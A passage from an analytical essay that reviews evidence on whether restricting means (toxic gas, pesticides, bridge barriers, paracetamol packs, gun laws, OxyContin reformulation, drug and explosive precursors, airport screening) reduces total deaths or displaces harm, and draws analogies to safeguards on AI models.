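Scotland and the Netherlands removed toxic gas at about the same time as England and Wales, but with much less effect on total suicides. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a review of 62 studies by Jessy Lim and colleagues, reports that gas suicides in Scotland fell from 4.2 to 0.2 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, while total suicides fell only from 9.1 to 8.2. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while total suicides rose from 66 to 86.

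Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argue that suicide was becoming more common in both Scotland and the Netherlands for unrelated reasons, which hid the benefit. They looked at which other methods had increased. A rise in other kinds of poisoning would suggest that people had switched methods, whereas a rise across all methods would suggest a general trend. They favoured the general trend but accepted that their evidence did not rule out switching. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, reports statistical analyses that found signs of switching in the Netherlands but none apparent in Scotland.

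In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 14 per million while suicides by other methods rose by 34. Switching to equally deadly methods could explain up to 14 of the 34. Unless the substitutes were much deadlier, at least 20 must have had another cause. In Scotland, suicides by other methods rose by about three quarters as much as gas suicides fell, which could be due to switching or to another cause.

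Lim and colleagues compared suicide rates before and after the change in 13 countries, counting England and Wales separately. Gas suicides fell in all of them. Suicides by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. Total suicides rose by between 12% and 34% in the Netherlands, West Germany, Belgium, Japan and Australia. Gas had caused only 4% to 21% of suicides in those five countries, so even if the change had prevented all of those deaths, the effect would have been easy to miss during a general increase.

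Lim and colleagues also tested, across all the poisons in their review, whether larger falls in suicide by the restricted method went with larger rises in suicide by other methods. A slope of −1 would mean full switching, and a slope of zero would mean none. They found a slope of −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14) and concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The published equation predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, but the test described requires the reverse. Suicides by other methods varied about two and a half times as widely as suicides by the restricted method, mostly for unrelated reasons, which flattens the slope. Even complete switching to other methods could therefore give a slope within the published interval.

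### Pesticide bans

Bans on highly toxic pesticides provide the strongest evidence that a restriction can lower total suicides. Steeg and colleagues report on a review by Rubbo and colleagues, one of the few they rated as high quality. In the review's better studies, suicides by pesticide fell by 28–61% and total suicides by 7–45%. Some of these studies, unlike most of the gas studies, accounted for trends that had begun before the bans. Bans also worked better than limiting sales to licensed users.

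Sri Lanka is the best-documented case. In 1995 it had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and poisoning, mostly with pesticides, accounted for about four in five suicides. The government banned the most toxic class of pesticides in stages between 1984 and 1995, then banned several other pesticides between 1998 and 2011.

*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, by Duleeka Knipe and colleagues, uses police records to show that suicides by poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 people in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Suicides by the second most common method rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8 in 2010–12. Even if that whole rise came from people who could no longer get the banned pesticides, it offset only about a sixth of the fall in poisoning suicides. According to Lim and colleagues, Sri Lanka had 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years.

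Hospital records show that this happened because more people survived poisoning, not because fewer people poisoned themselves. Between 2004 and 2010, the rate of admissions for poisoning rose by 41% among men and 56% among women, while the share of pesticide patients who died fell by about half. Better hospital treatment may explain part of the improvement. Hospitals counted some transferred patients twice, but this should not have affected the trend.

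The bans do not explain the whole decline, because suicide among people aged 17–25 began to fall in the early 1980s, before most of the bans took effect. Knipe and colleagues suggest that growing awareness may have changed how shops sold pesticides and how farmers stored them, and that many young women moved to cities or abroad for work. They think the civil war is an unlikely explanation, because suicide started to rise before the war and began falling 14 years before it ended.

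Sri Lanka's earliest bans, on five pesticides in the 1970s, had little effect on suicide. Either few people had used those products for suicide, or other toxic products quickly replaced them. The later bans removed a whole class of the most toxic products, so the nearest substitute was less dangerous. A rule that removes one capable AI model while similar ones stay available would resemble the 1970s bans.

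A later round of bans gives a cleaner comparison because it covers only a few years. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides in Sri Lanka fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people and all suicides fell from 18.3 to 14.3, while the rate of suicide by other methods hardly changed.

In South Korea, pesticide suicides fell by 49% in the two years after the government began banning one weedkiller, and all suicides fell by 13%. But the overall suicide rate fell by 4.6 per 100,000, and the pesticide suicide rate fell by only 2.6. The ban cannot account for the rest of the decline, so something else must have been reducing suicide at the same time.

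Background trends also complicate the evidence from Taiwan. Lin and Lu (2011), in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, studied the decade after the government restricted pesticides. Between 1983 and 1993, suicides by poisoning, mostly with pesticides, fell from 12.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 among men and from 10.0 to 2.6 among women. They found no general rise in other methods, and only limited signs of switching among men aged 25–44. But the number of people working in farming was also falling, and suicides by the other main method declined too. Anyone who attributes the poor results in the Netherlands to a background trend should therefore attribute part of Taiwan's decline to one as well.

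Taiwan's improvement did not last either. Suicide overall began to rise after 1993 and by 2010 was higher than in 1987. Pesticide suicides were still falling, but newer methods had become common. In India, pesticide suicides roughly halved between 2001 and 2014, but suicides by another method increased rapidly and the total probably did not fall.

### Barriers at frequently used sites

Barriers are very effective at preventing suicides at the sites where they are installed. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of bridges, cliffs and railways, and looked for changes in suicides elsewhere. It reports incidence rate ratios, the rate after an intervention divided by the rate before it, so a ratio of 0.77 is a fall of 23%.

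| Suicides counted | Ratio after restricting access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the site itself | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| At other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| By the same method anywhere in the area studied | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| By other methods | 1.04 | 0.90–1.22 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

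Deaths at the sites fell by 91% and deaths by the same method fell by 23%, so the barriers did not simply move deaths to other sites. The result for all suicides is uninformative. The method accounted for only about 5% of suicides in some of the areas studied, so a 23% fall would reduce the total there by about 1% even if nobody switched to another method. The confidence interval for the total runs from a 17% fall to a 14% rise, which is too wide to show whether people switched.

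AI safeguards could have the same problem. If only a small share of attackers would ever use a particular chatbot, its safeguards could stop all of those attackers without a visible change in the number of attacks.

Opponents of barriers often cite an earlier review, published in 2013 by the same research group. It found that suicides by jumping fell by 86% at protected sites and rose by 44% at others nearby, for a net fall of 28%. Most of that rise came from the early Toronto study, and it disappeared when the Toronto researchers added more years of data. Steeg and colleagues still quote the 44% figure without mentioning this revision.

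The newer analysis also has weaknesses. It could not adjust for population growth, so it overstates displacement. Few of the studies had data on nearby sites, and the ratio of 1.19 for sites of other types is consistent with some displacement.

In Australia, over 70% of those who died by suicide at well-known sites lived more than five kilometres away. Too and colleagues suggest that people choose these sites because of their reputation or a personal meaning. If so, a less famous bridge is a poor substitute even when it is closer. Someone seeking technical help from an AI system would probably not feel a similar attachment to one product.

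### Pack sizes and firearm laws

In 1998, Britain limited the amount of paracetamol, a common painkiller, that shops could sell in one pack. Five years later, suicides with paracetamol in England and Wales were 40% lower, according to Lim and colleagues. Suicides by other methods had hardly changed. Paracetamol had accounted for only about 3% of suicides, so the policy could have lowered the total by at most about 3%.

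The early evidence was less clear. Steeg and colleagues describe a review in which hospital admissions for paracetamol poisoning fell by 11–31% in five of six studies, but results for deaths were mixed. Most of those studies followed people for only a year or two, and later ones found reductions in both deaths and poisonings. The pack limit doesn't stop anyone from visiting several shops, so its apparent success suggests that a small inconvenience can change what some people do.

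Firearm laws have had smaller effects on suicide than might be expected, given that more than half of suicides in the United States involve firearms. A law that really reduced access could greatly reduce the total. *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* examined 36 studies with comparison groups, most of them about firearm laws. Stricter laws were associated with a small reduction in suicide deaths, if any. None of the studies was a high-quality randomised trial.

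Most gun laws change who can buy a gun but leave the guns people already own in their homes, so in the formula c is low even though d is high. Lim and colleagues cite estimates that a 10% fall in US gun ownership is associated with a 4.2% fall in firearm suicides and a 2.5% fall in all suicides. Because firearms are used in somewhat more than half of US suicides, these figures imply little switching to other methods. The main difficulty may therefore be reducing access.

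Older studies are less consistent on whether people switch methods. Lester found that US states with stricter handgun laws had fewer firearm suicides and no significant difference in suicides by other methods. Restrictions on buying and selling guns seemed to matter more than restrictions on carrying them, which showed no apparent effect. But when he compared regions by gun ownership, those with more guns had more firearm suicides and fewer by other methods, as switching would produce. States and regions differ in many other ways, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

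Steeg and colleagues report that firearm suicides among young people fell after new restrictions in five of six studies, but their overall suicide rates did not. Firearms were an uncommon method for young people in the countries studied, so the drop may have been too small to show in the overall rate, as with barriers.

### How reliable the reviews are

Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews they assessed as critically low in quality, meaning that each had at least two serious weaknesses. Usually, the review's authors had not registered a plan in advance and had not listed the studies they excluded, with reasons. Some of the reviews were written before researchers were expected to register their plans. A critically low rating means that readers can't check how a review's authors chose their evidence, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

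Overlap between reviews is a more serious problem for barriers. Ten reviews support them, but those reviews draw on only 22 original studies, many of them about the same few bridges. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent reviews would be.

Almost all the original studies are observational, and many simply compare the years before and after a change. A better method, interrupted time series analysis, projects the earlier trend forward and measures the difference between that projection and what happened. Only 4 of the 62 studies in Lim and colleagues' review used it. The evidence on pesticides is more reliable than the rest partly because more of the recent pesticide studies use this method.

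### Two reasons restrictions can save lives

Short suicidal crises lower r, because some people whose method is unavailable never try another. Less deadly substitutes lower h. Total deaths depend only on the product r × h, so they cannot be used alone to separate the two effects, but data on attempts can help.

Sarchiapone and colleagues rely on both explanations. They describe restriction as a way to delay an attempt until the period of high risk has passed. The main support is Barber and Miller's evidence that suicidal periods are often short and that most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

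Both findings probably make restriction look somewhat better than it is. The survey on suicidal periods asked people who had seriously considered suicide, most of whom had presumably not made a dangerous attempt. Doctors may also have treated survivors after an attempt, whereas someone who finds a barrier on a bridge may go home without anyone knowing. Still, delay would be worthless only if people stopped before an attempt had a much higher rate of later suicide than survivors do.

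There is more direct evidence that people switch to less deadly methods. In Sri Lanka, hospital admissions rose while deaths fell. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes a similar pattern in Western Samoa, where suicides rose when a toxic weedkiller arrived and fell after it was banned. Suicide attempts did not follow the same course. In both countries, the restriction saved lives without making people less likely to harm themselves.

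This second explanation applies better to AI misuse because it requires only that attackers' fallback methods be less likely to succeed. It can hold even if attackers are not impulsive and do not change their minds.

Researchers have also studied the reverse situation, in which a new method becomes popular. This is closer to the case of AI, which adds a possible method of attack to those that already exist. *Suicide epidemics* examined three such cases in England and Wales and in Taiwan, which together involved about 37,000 deaths. Total suicide rates generally rose as the new method spread, but by very different amounts. The paper could not measure how many of the deaths were additional, meaning that they would not have happened without the new method. Its estimate of 205 to 312 extra deaths a year assumes that 30% were, a figure taken from the British gas experience.

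### When total deaths fall

The table compares the main restrictions. The changes in all suicides include the effects of anything else that happened in the same years.

| Restriction | Share of suicides beforehand | Change in the restricted method | Change in all suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic gas, England and Wales, 1963–75 | 41% | −99% | −35% |
| Less toxic gas, Scotland, 1962–75 | 46% | −95% | −10% |
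| Less toxic gas, Netherlands, 1962–73 | 21% | −97% | +31% |
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka, 2011–15 | 46% | −51% | −22% |
| Pesticide ban, South Korea, 2011–13 | 15% | −49% | −13% |
| Pesticide restrictions, Taiwan, men, 1983–93 | 54% | −71% | −45% |
| Barriers at frequently used sites | About 5% | −23% | −3%, could be chance |
| Paracetamol pack sizes, England and Wales, after five years | 3% | −40% | About −3%, could be chance |
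| Firearm laws, mostly in the United States | Over half | Small fall, if any | Small fall, if any |

All the large falls in total suicide deaths followed restrictions on a common method, but such restrictions did not always lead to one. Scotland and the firearm laws are examples.

Coverage matters too, as it did with steering locks. The change in the gas supply eventually reached every household, and no one could opt out. Rules that made car exhaust less toxic applied only to new cars, so their effect was slower and less reliable. In Australia, suicides by car exhaust were 36% higher ten years after the rules began. Firearm laws that leave existing guns in place have a similar weakness. AI safeguards that applied only to new models would have it too, because people could keep using older models they had already downloaded.

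The alternatives are harder to judge in advance. Lin and Lu list six studies in which some people did switch, usually men or young people, and usually to a method similar to the one they had lost. They discuss three influences on switching: how easy the alternative is to get, how acceptable people find it, and how popular it already is. In Taiwan, other toxic products were easy to get, but hardly anyone used them for suicide in the 1980s, which Lin and Lu think may explain why so few people switched. Easy access was not enough to make these products substitutes, at least until other people started using them.

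## Natural experiments on guns, drugs and terrorism

Suicide is an imperfect guide to AI misuse. Suicidal crises are often short, and nobody makes money by supplying a new method when one disappears. Someone who plans to kill other people may prepare for months, which leaves time to find an alternative, and drug dealers who lose one product will look for another to sell. Restrictions on guns, drugs and explosives are therefore a harder test of means restriction. The right measure is still total deaths from homicide, overdose or terrorism, whatever the weapon or drug.

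### Australia's 1996 gun law

In 1996 a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania, and Australia's states and territories responded with the National Firearms Agreement. The agreement, described in Ramchand and Saunders's *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away* (2021), banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns, with a few exemptions. It also required owners to have a licence and a genuine reason for having a gun, and each purchase required a separate permit and a 28-day wait. By 2001 the government had bought back about 660,000 of the banned guns, roughly a fifth of the country's guns. The share of households with a gun fell from 15.3% in the late 1990s to 6.2% in 2004–05.

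Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), in *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013*, counted shootings that killed at least five people besides the attacker. There were 13 in the 18 years up to 1996 and none from 1997 to May 2016. If such shootings had been independent and equally likely throughout, the chance of all 13 happening before the 1996 reforms would be about 1 in 13,000.

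That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Mass shootings can cluster because one may encourage another, and governments tend to pass laws after an unusually bad run. Ramchand and Saunders also note that mass shootings were already becoming less common before 1996. Even so, they include mass shootings among the outcomes where the evidence best fits an effect of the law.

The quiet period ended in 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot dead six members of his family. In December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police shot one suspect dead and charged his son with murder and terrorism. The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reports that the state has since limited most owners to four guns each and offers up to A$1,000 for each gun above the limit. The buyback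 began in November, according to The Point's *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback* (2026). A national scheme has stalled because governments disagree about who should pay for it and how to run it.

The Bondi attackers used legally obtained guns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. The new four-gun limit may block few attacks of this kind, because four guns are enough for a massacre. Tighter licence checks, which the federal government also introduced, could do more. The same package included a crackdown on hate, so Australia is restricting means while also trying to influence motives. Researchers will find it difficult to separate the two effects.

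Counts of mass shootings also exclude mass killings by other methods. An arsonist killed 15 people at a hostel in Queensland in 2000, and a man with a knife killed six at a shopping centre in Sydney in 2024. A full test of the law would have to include mass killings of every kind, though neither of these cases shows that a would-be gunman switched methods.

### Gun homicides and all homicides in Australia

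Ordinary homicides are more common than mass shootings, so they are easier to study. The table gives rates per 100,000 people from Ramchand and Saunders, whose figures exclude mass shootings.

| Year | Gun homicides | Other homicides | All homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.14 |
| 1996 | 0.40 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| 2013 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Between 1996 and 2013, gun homicides fell by 63% and other homicides by 33%, so killers did not switch to other weapons in large numbers. But gun homicides had already fallen by 47% before the law, and a gun law does not obviously explain why stabbings and beatings became rarer. Chapman, Alpers and Jones found that gun homicides fell slightly faster after 1996 than before, though the difference could be due to chance. They concluded that they could not tell whether the law had caused the fall in gun deaths.

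In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, Leigh and Neill (2010) compared Australian states that handed in more guns per person with states that handed in fewer. They estimated that the buyback reduced gun suicides by almost 80%. Their estimate for gun homicides was about as large but much less precise, and they found no significant change in deaths by other methods.

Ramchand and Saunders describe a later study by Bartos and colleagues, who compared Australia with a weighted average of 28 other countries. Total homicides fell about 50% more than that comparison predicted. However, the gap was widest in 2002, six years after the law and the same year Australia adopted a separate agreement on handguns.

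The most convincing homicide result is that gun killings of women dropped after the 1996 agreement denied gun licences to people under domestic violence orders, while Ramchand and Saunders report no clear change in gun killings of men. Removing an abuser's gun can save a life even if he switches to another weapon, as long as that weapon is less deadly. He might well switch, because he has a particular victim and often a lasting grievance. *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* (Zimring, 1968) found that gun attacks in Chicago were about five times as likely to kill as knife attacks. If that difference came entirely from the weapon, h would be 0.2, and a restriction would prevent 80% of the deaths it targeted even if every blocked attacker used a knife instead. Some of the difference probably comes from the attackers, because those most determined to kill may choose guns.

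Gun homicides were a quarter of all homicides in Australia in 1996. If a law had halved them without any killers switching to other weapons, total homicides would have fallen by about 13%, which is hard to detect while homicides of every kind are falling.

### Purchase laws and magazine limits in the United States

American states change their gun laws at different times, which gives researchers better comparison groups. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, reviewed 207 studies of 18 kinds of gun policy in the fifth edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*. It rates the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. A limited rating may be based on a single sound study, while a supportive rating requires several that found effects in the same direction.

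In that edition, RAND found limited evidence that permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to get a licence before buying a gun, reduce both gun homicides and total homicides, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). RAND is more confident about these laws than it was in earlier editions.

Connecticut introduced a gun permit requirement in 1995, and Missouri repealed its own in 2007. McCourt and colleagues (2020), in *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States*, estimated that gun homicides fell by 28% in Connecticut and rose by 47% in Missouri, compared with what would have happened without the changes. Rudolph and colleagues (2015) found no matching change in Connecticut homicides by other means. This is some evidence against a general decline in violence and a switch to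 other weapons, the two possibilities that complicate the Australian research. But two states are a small sample, and the size of the Connecticut estimate depends on the years and comparison states chosen.

Waiting periods, which make buyers wait several days before they collect a gun, have moderate evidence of reducing total homicides but only limited evidence of reducing gun homicides. This is odd, because they should reduce total homicides mainly by reducing gun homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates a ratio of 0.99 for the effect on gun homicides from the fifth year after a law begins, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14 and a 53% probability that the law reduces gun homicides. A waiting period probably does more to stop someone in a sudden rage than someone planning a murder, who can buy the gun a week earlier.

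"Shall-issue" laws make guns easier to carry by requiring officials to give a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic conditions. Napoletano reports "supportive" evidence, RAND's highest rating, that these laws increase both gun homicides and total homicides. If people who wanted to kill used whatever weapon was available, making guns easier to carry would change the weapon used but not the total. The finding is therefore some of the best evidence against complete substitution in homicide, though the laws may also increase killings in other ways, for example by making guns easier to steal.

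RAND finds limited evidence that permit laws and bans on high-capacity magazines reduce the number of mass shootings or the number of people killed in them. Smaller magazines make a shooter stop to reload more often, which gives potential victims more chances to escape or fight back, though the attack may still happen. An AI safeguard could similarly leave an attacker with a less ambitious plan rather than no plan.

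The evidence on mass shootings is weak mainly because they are rare. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* explains that inadequate evidence for a policy does not mean the policy has no effect. The same caution applies to AI safeguards, because catastrophic misuse would be rarer still.

RAND also finds moderate evidence that taking gun rights from people under domestic violence restraining orders reduces killings of intimate partners, both overall and by gun. The evidence is stronger where the law also makes them surrender the guns they own. Courts issue these orders because someone has already threatened or hurt another person, so the restriction applies to a small, high-risk group. An AI company can similarly ban a user who has described a plan to hurt people, but it may not know who that user is or whether they have opened another account.

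### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly, but people who misused it could crush the original pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. The change hardly affected patients who swallowed their pills as prescribed, so it looked like an excellent restriction by the standard of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

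Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common before the drug was reformulated in 2010 with states where it had been rare. The reformulation should have had more effect in the first group. OxyContin misuse did fall further there, but heroin deaths also rose much faster, starting almost immediately. They allowed for differences in the misuse of other painkillers, which makes it less likely that heroin deaths rose faster because those states had worse drug problems in general. They estimated that the reformulation could explain as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths after 2010.

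Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion from the timing. Using a statistical method that searches for the month in which a trend changes, they found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began climbing the following month. Heroin deaths rose more in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easy to get. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall, because each death the new pills prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

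In the formula for total deaths, that result means r × h was about 1. The benefit would disappear even if only a quarter of the people who gave up OxyContin moved to heroin (r = 0.25), if heroin was four times as deadly for them (h = 4). Heroin is more dangerous partly because users can't tell how strong each batch is, whereas a factory-made pill contains a known dose.

The longer-term results were worse. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the states most exposed to the reformulation later had faster growth in total overdose deaths, including deaths from cocaine and from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. They argue that people who moved from pills to heroin enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers then introduced new products to it. Geography may explain part of this pattern, because fentanyl spread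 first in the eastern United States for reasons that had little to do with OxyContin.

The original formula cannot describe this kind of harm, because it counts only people who would have used the restricted method. Adding a term m for extra deaths among everyone else, as a share of all deaths before the restriction, gives:

**Fall in total deaths = d × c × (1 − r × h) − m**

Suppose OxyContin had caused 20% of deaths and the new pills blocked half of those (d = 0.2, c = 0.5). With r × h = 1 and m = 0.05, total deaths would rise by 5%. AI restrictions could have a similar side effect if users tired of refusals turn to models without safeguards and encourage developers to make better ones. Attackers, who might never have created that demand themselves, could then use the better models. Most users who switch would probably have harmless reasons, so unnecessary refusals may add more to m than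 refusals of the few requests from real attackers.

### Ingredients for methamphetamine and fentanyl

Governments can also restrict drugs by controlling the chemicals needed to make them. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration closed two companies that supplied more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) uses California records to study the aftermath.

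The price of methamphetamine initially tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50% and admissions for treatment by 35%. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially. As producers found other sources, the price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests nearly did so within 18 months.

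A temporary effect can still be worth having. If the reduction in hospital admissions began at 50% and shrank steadily to zero over 18 months, the policy would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. But anyone who measured its effect after two months would have thought the policy far more successful than it was.

Later controls had even less effect on drug use. In the mid-2000s, American states restricted sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine in small home laboratories. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, found that the number of laboratories fell by 36% but found no change in the drug's price, purity or use. Large producers in Mexico could supply the market without those medicines. The laws still had some value, because home laboratories cause fires and expose children to toxic chemicals.

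The recent fall in fentanyl deaths may be a more encouraging case. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, deaths involving fentanyl and similar drugs fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to 48,000 in 2024, while all overdose deaths fell from about 110,000 to 80,000. Since the total fell by slightly more than the number involving fentanyl, there is no sign that other drugs replaced fentanyl as a cause of death that year.

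Researchers disagree about why overdose deaths fell in the United States. Wider use of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, probably helped, as did better access to treatment. Deaths might have fallen anyway, because so many of the people at highest risk had already died. Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Illicit Fentanyl Trade Experience a Supply Shock?*, argue that the supply of fentanyl shrank. Their evidence is that fentanyl became less pure at about the time deaths fell, users complained online of shortages, and deaths also fell in Canada, which had different policies. They suggest that Chinese action against companies selling the ingredients may be responsible, but cannot confirm it.

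If this is right, controlling ingredients saved many thousands of lives in a market where suppliers had strong reasons to adapt. The effect has already lasted two years, longer than the methamphetamine shortage, but it may not be permanent, and dealers have begun mixing other dangerous drugs into what they sell.

### Airport screening

From 1961 to 1972, hijackers seized American airliners with increasing frequency, often to reach Cuba or to demand a ransom. In January 1973 the United States began screening all passengers with metal detectors, and other countries followed. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) estimated that without screening there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place.

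Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 to test whether terrorists turned to other kinds of attack when one kind became harder. Their model predicted the number of each type of attack from recent numbers of every type, so they could check whether one rose as another fell. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Similarly, after the United States strengthened its embassies, attackers more often assassinated officials elsewhere.

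The substitutes may have been more harmful than hijacking. Most hijackings at that time ended without deaths, unlike assassinations, so a count of incidents could show a benefit even if deaths rose. However, Enders and Sandler had no comparison group of countries that faced the same terrorist movements without metal detectors. International terrorism was growing and changing in the early 1970s, so some of the other attacks would probably have increased anyway.

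*Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) found that only seven of more than 20,000 publications on terrorism contained reasonably rigorous evaluations of a counter-terrorism measure. Its analysis supported both of Enders and Sandler's main findings, that metal detectors reduced hijackings and that other attacks increased, including attacks that killed or injured people. However, Enders, Sandler and their colleagues had produced much of that evidence from overlapping data, so the review is only partly independent confirmation.

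*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) examined 1,101 hijacking attempts around the world between 1931 and 2003. Metal detectors and related policies significantly reduced hijackings by people who were not terrorists, such as those who wanted transport to Cuba or money. The study found no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists, though these were less common, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Metal detectors may therefore have blocked most attempts while doing little about the most dangerous ones, a difference that an average across all hijackings would hide.

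### Explosive ingredients

Many chemicals that can be used to make bombs also have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning or industry. The European Union has restricted which of these the public can buy since 2014, and it tightened the rules in 2021. Sellers must refuse certain products above a set strength unless the buyer has a licence, and must report suspicious purchases, thefts and losses to the authorities. Businesses and farmers can still buy what they need.

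Nobody has reliably measured how many attacks such controls prevent. Bombings are rare in Europe, most countries introduced the rules at about the same time, and police keep details of failed plots secret. The number of reports from shops is a poor substitute, because it may rise with better staff training even if the number of plots stays the same.

The Afghan government banned a common fertiliser in 2010 because insurgents were using it in roadside bombs. Smugglers continued to bring it in from Pakistan, and bomb makers turned to other ingredients. The number of bomb attacks kept rising over the following year. This was a weak test of controls, because the government did not control much of the country or its border, but it shows how an organised group with a supply line and time can get around a ban.

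*Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (US National Academies, 2018) recommended controlling several chemicals together, because restricting only one may push bomb makers towards another. For the same reason, Sri Lanka's pesticide bans worked better once they covered a whole class of products.

Controls that require reporting can also alert the police when someone tries to buy a restricted chemical. The formula treats blocked attackers as free to try again, but some will be under investigation or in prison. AI companies can get the same benefit by monitoring dangerous requests and reporting credible threats, though not when a user moves to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

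### When harm moves elsewhere

Three features help explain why displacement was worse in some of these cases than in others: a supplier who profits from replacing the restricted product, a planner with time to find an alternative, and a substitute that is at least as harmful. The supplier and the planner raise r, and the harmful substitute raises h.

| Restriction | Supplier who profits from a replacement? | User with time to plan? | Substitute at least as harmful? | What happened |
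|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian gun law | Few legal suppliers of banned guns | Varies | Usually not | No rise in other homicides; effect on gun homicides uncertain |
| OxyContin reformulation | Yes | Yes, regular users | Yes | No fall in opioid deaths at first, later a rise in overdose deaths |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Yes | Yes, producers | Yes, the same drug | Large effect that mostly faded within 18 months |
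| Metal detectors | No | Yes, for terrorist groups | Sometimes | Fewer hijackings, more attacks of other kinds |
| Fentanyl ingredients | Yes | Yes | Not so far | Total overdose deaths fell; cause disputed |

These predictors are a reasonable hypothesis, but they come from the same few cases they explain, and nobody has tested them on new ones. Fentanyl is already a partial exception, because total deaths fell even though its suppliers are rich and experienced. A shortage may last longer when the product depends on chemicals from a small number of companies in one country, and something similar could be true of the most advanced AI chips.

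Attackers who want to cause a catastrophe are usually not in a hurry. They are also too few to give any company a commercial reason to build a model for them, unlike the millions of regular customers who support a drug market. The danger is that a company will build an unrestricted model for another group, such as researchers, writers or ordinary criminals, and attackers will use it too. A developer who releases a model's weights supplies everyone at once, while a drug dealer has to find each new customer.

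When a restriction blocks one method, nearly all patient attackers will switch to another, so the restriction's benefit depends almost entirely on how much less harmful the substitute is.

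## Trials of programmes that reduce the wish to harm

Programmes that change motives avoid the problem of substitution. They are also easier to test than a bridge barrier or a gun law, because researchers can offer them to randomly chosen people and compare those people with the rest. But few of these trials measure deaths. Most measure arrests, repeat self-harm or questionnaire answers, which could all improve while the rarest and worst outcomes stay the same.

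### Treatment after self-harm

People who have recently harmed themselves are an obvious group to treat because about 439 in every 100,000 die by suicide in the following year, 37 times the rate in the general population. The risk is highest in the first month. *Acute-Phase Interventions After Self-Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 randomised trials with 22,654 participants. In each trial, treatment began within a month of the self-harm, and the pooled analyses compared it with usual care.

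No type of treatment significantly reduced repeat self-harm, but two reduced suicide. Problem-solving therapy, which teaches patients to work through difficulties in steps, had an odds ratio of 0.45 for suicide after 6 to 12 months (95% confidence interval 0.29–0.70). Brief contact, in which staff stay in touch through visits, calls, texts or postcards, had an odds ratio of 0.34 after more than a year (0.15–0.79). Because deaths were rare, these odds ratios nearly equal ratios of death rates, so the suicide rates were about 55% and 66% lower.

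Effects that large would be remarkable, but only eight trials contributed to the pooled results for suicide at 6 to 12 months, and only seven to the later results. It is also unclear why patients would harm themselves about as often but die less. Something similar happened in Sri Lanka, where the pesticide bans made poisoning less deadly, but therapy does not obviously make self-harm less deadly. Roncete and colleagues think the trials recorded such different kinds of self-harm that averaging the results may have hidden a real benefit.

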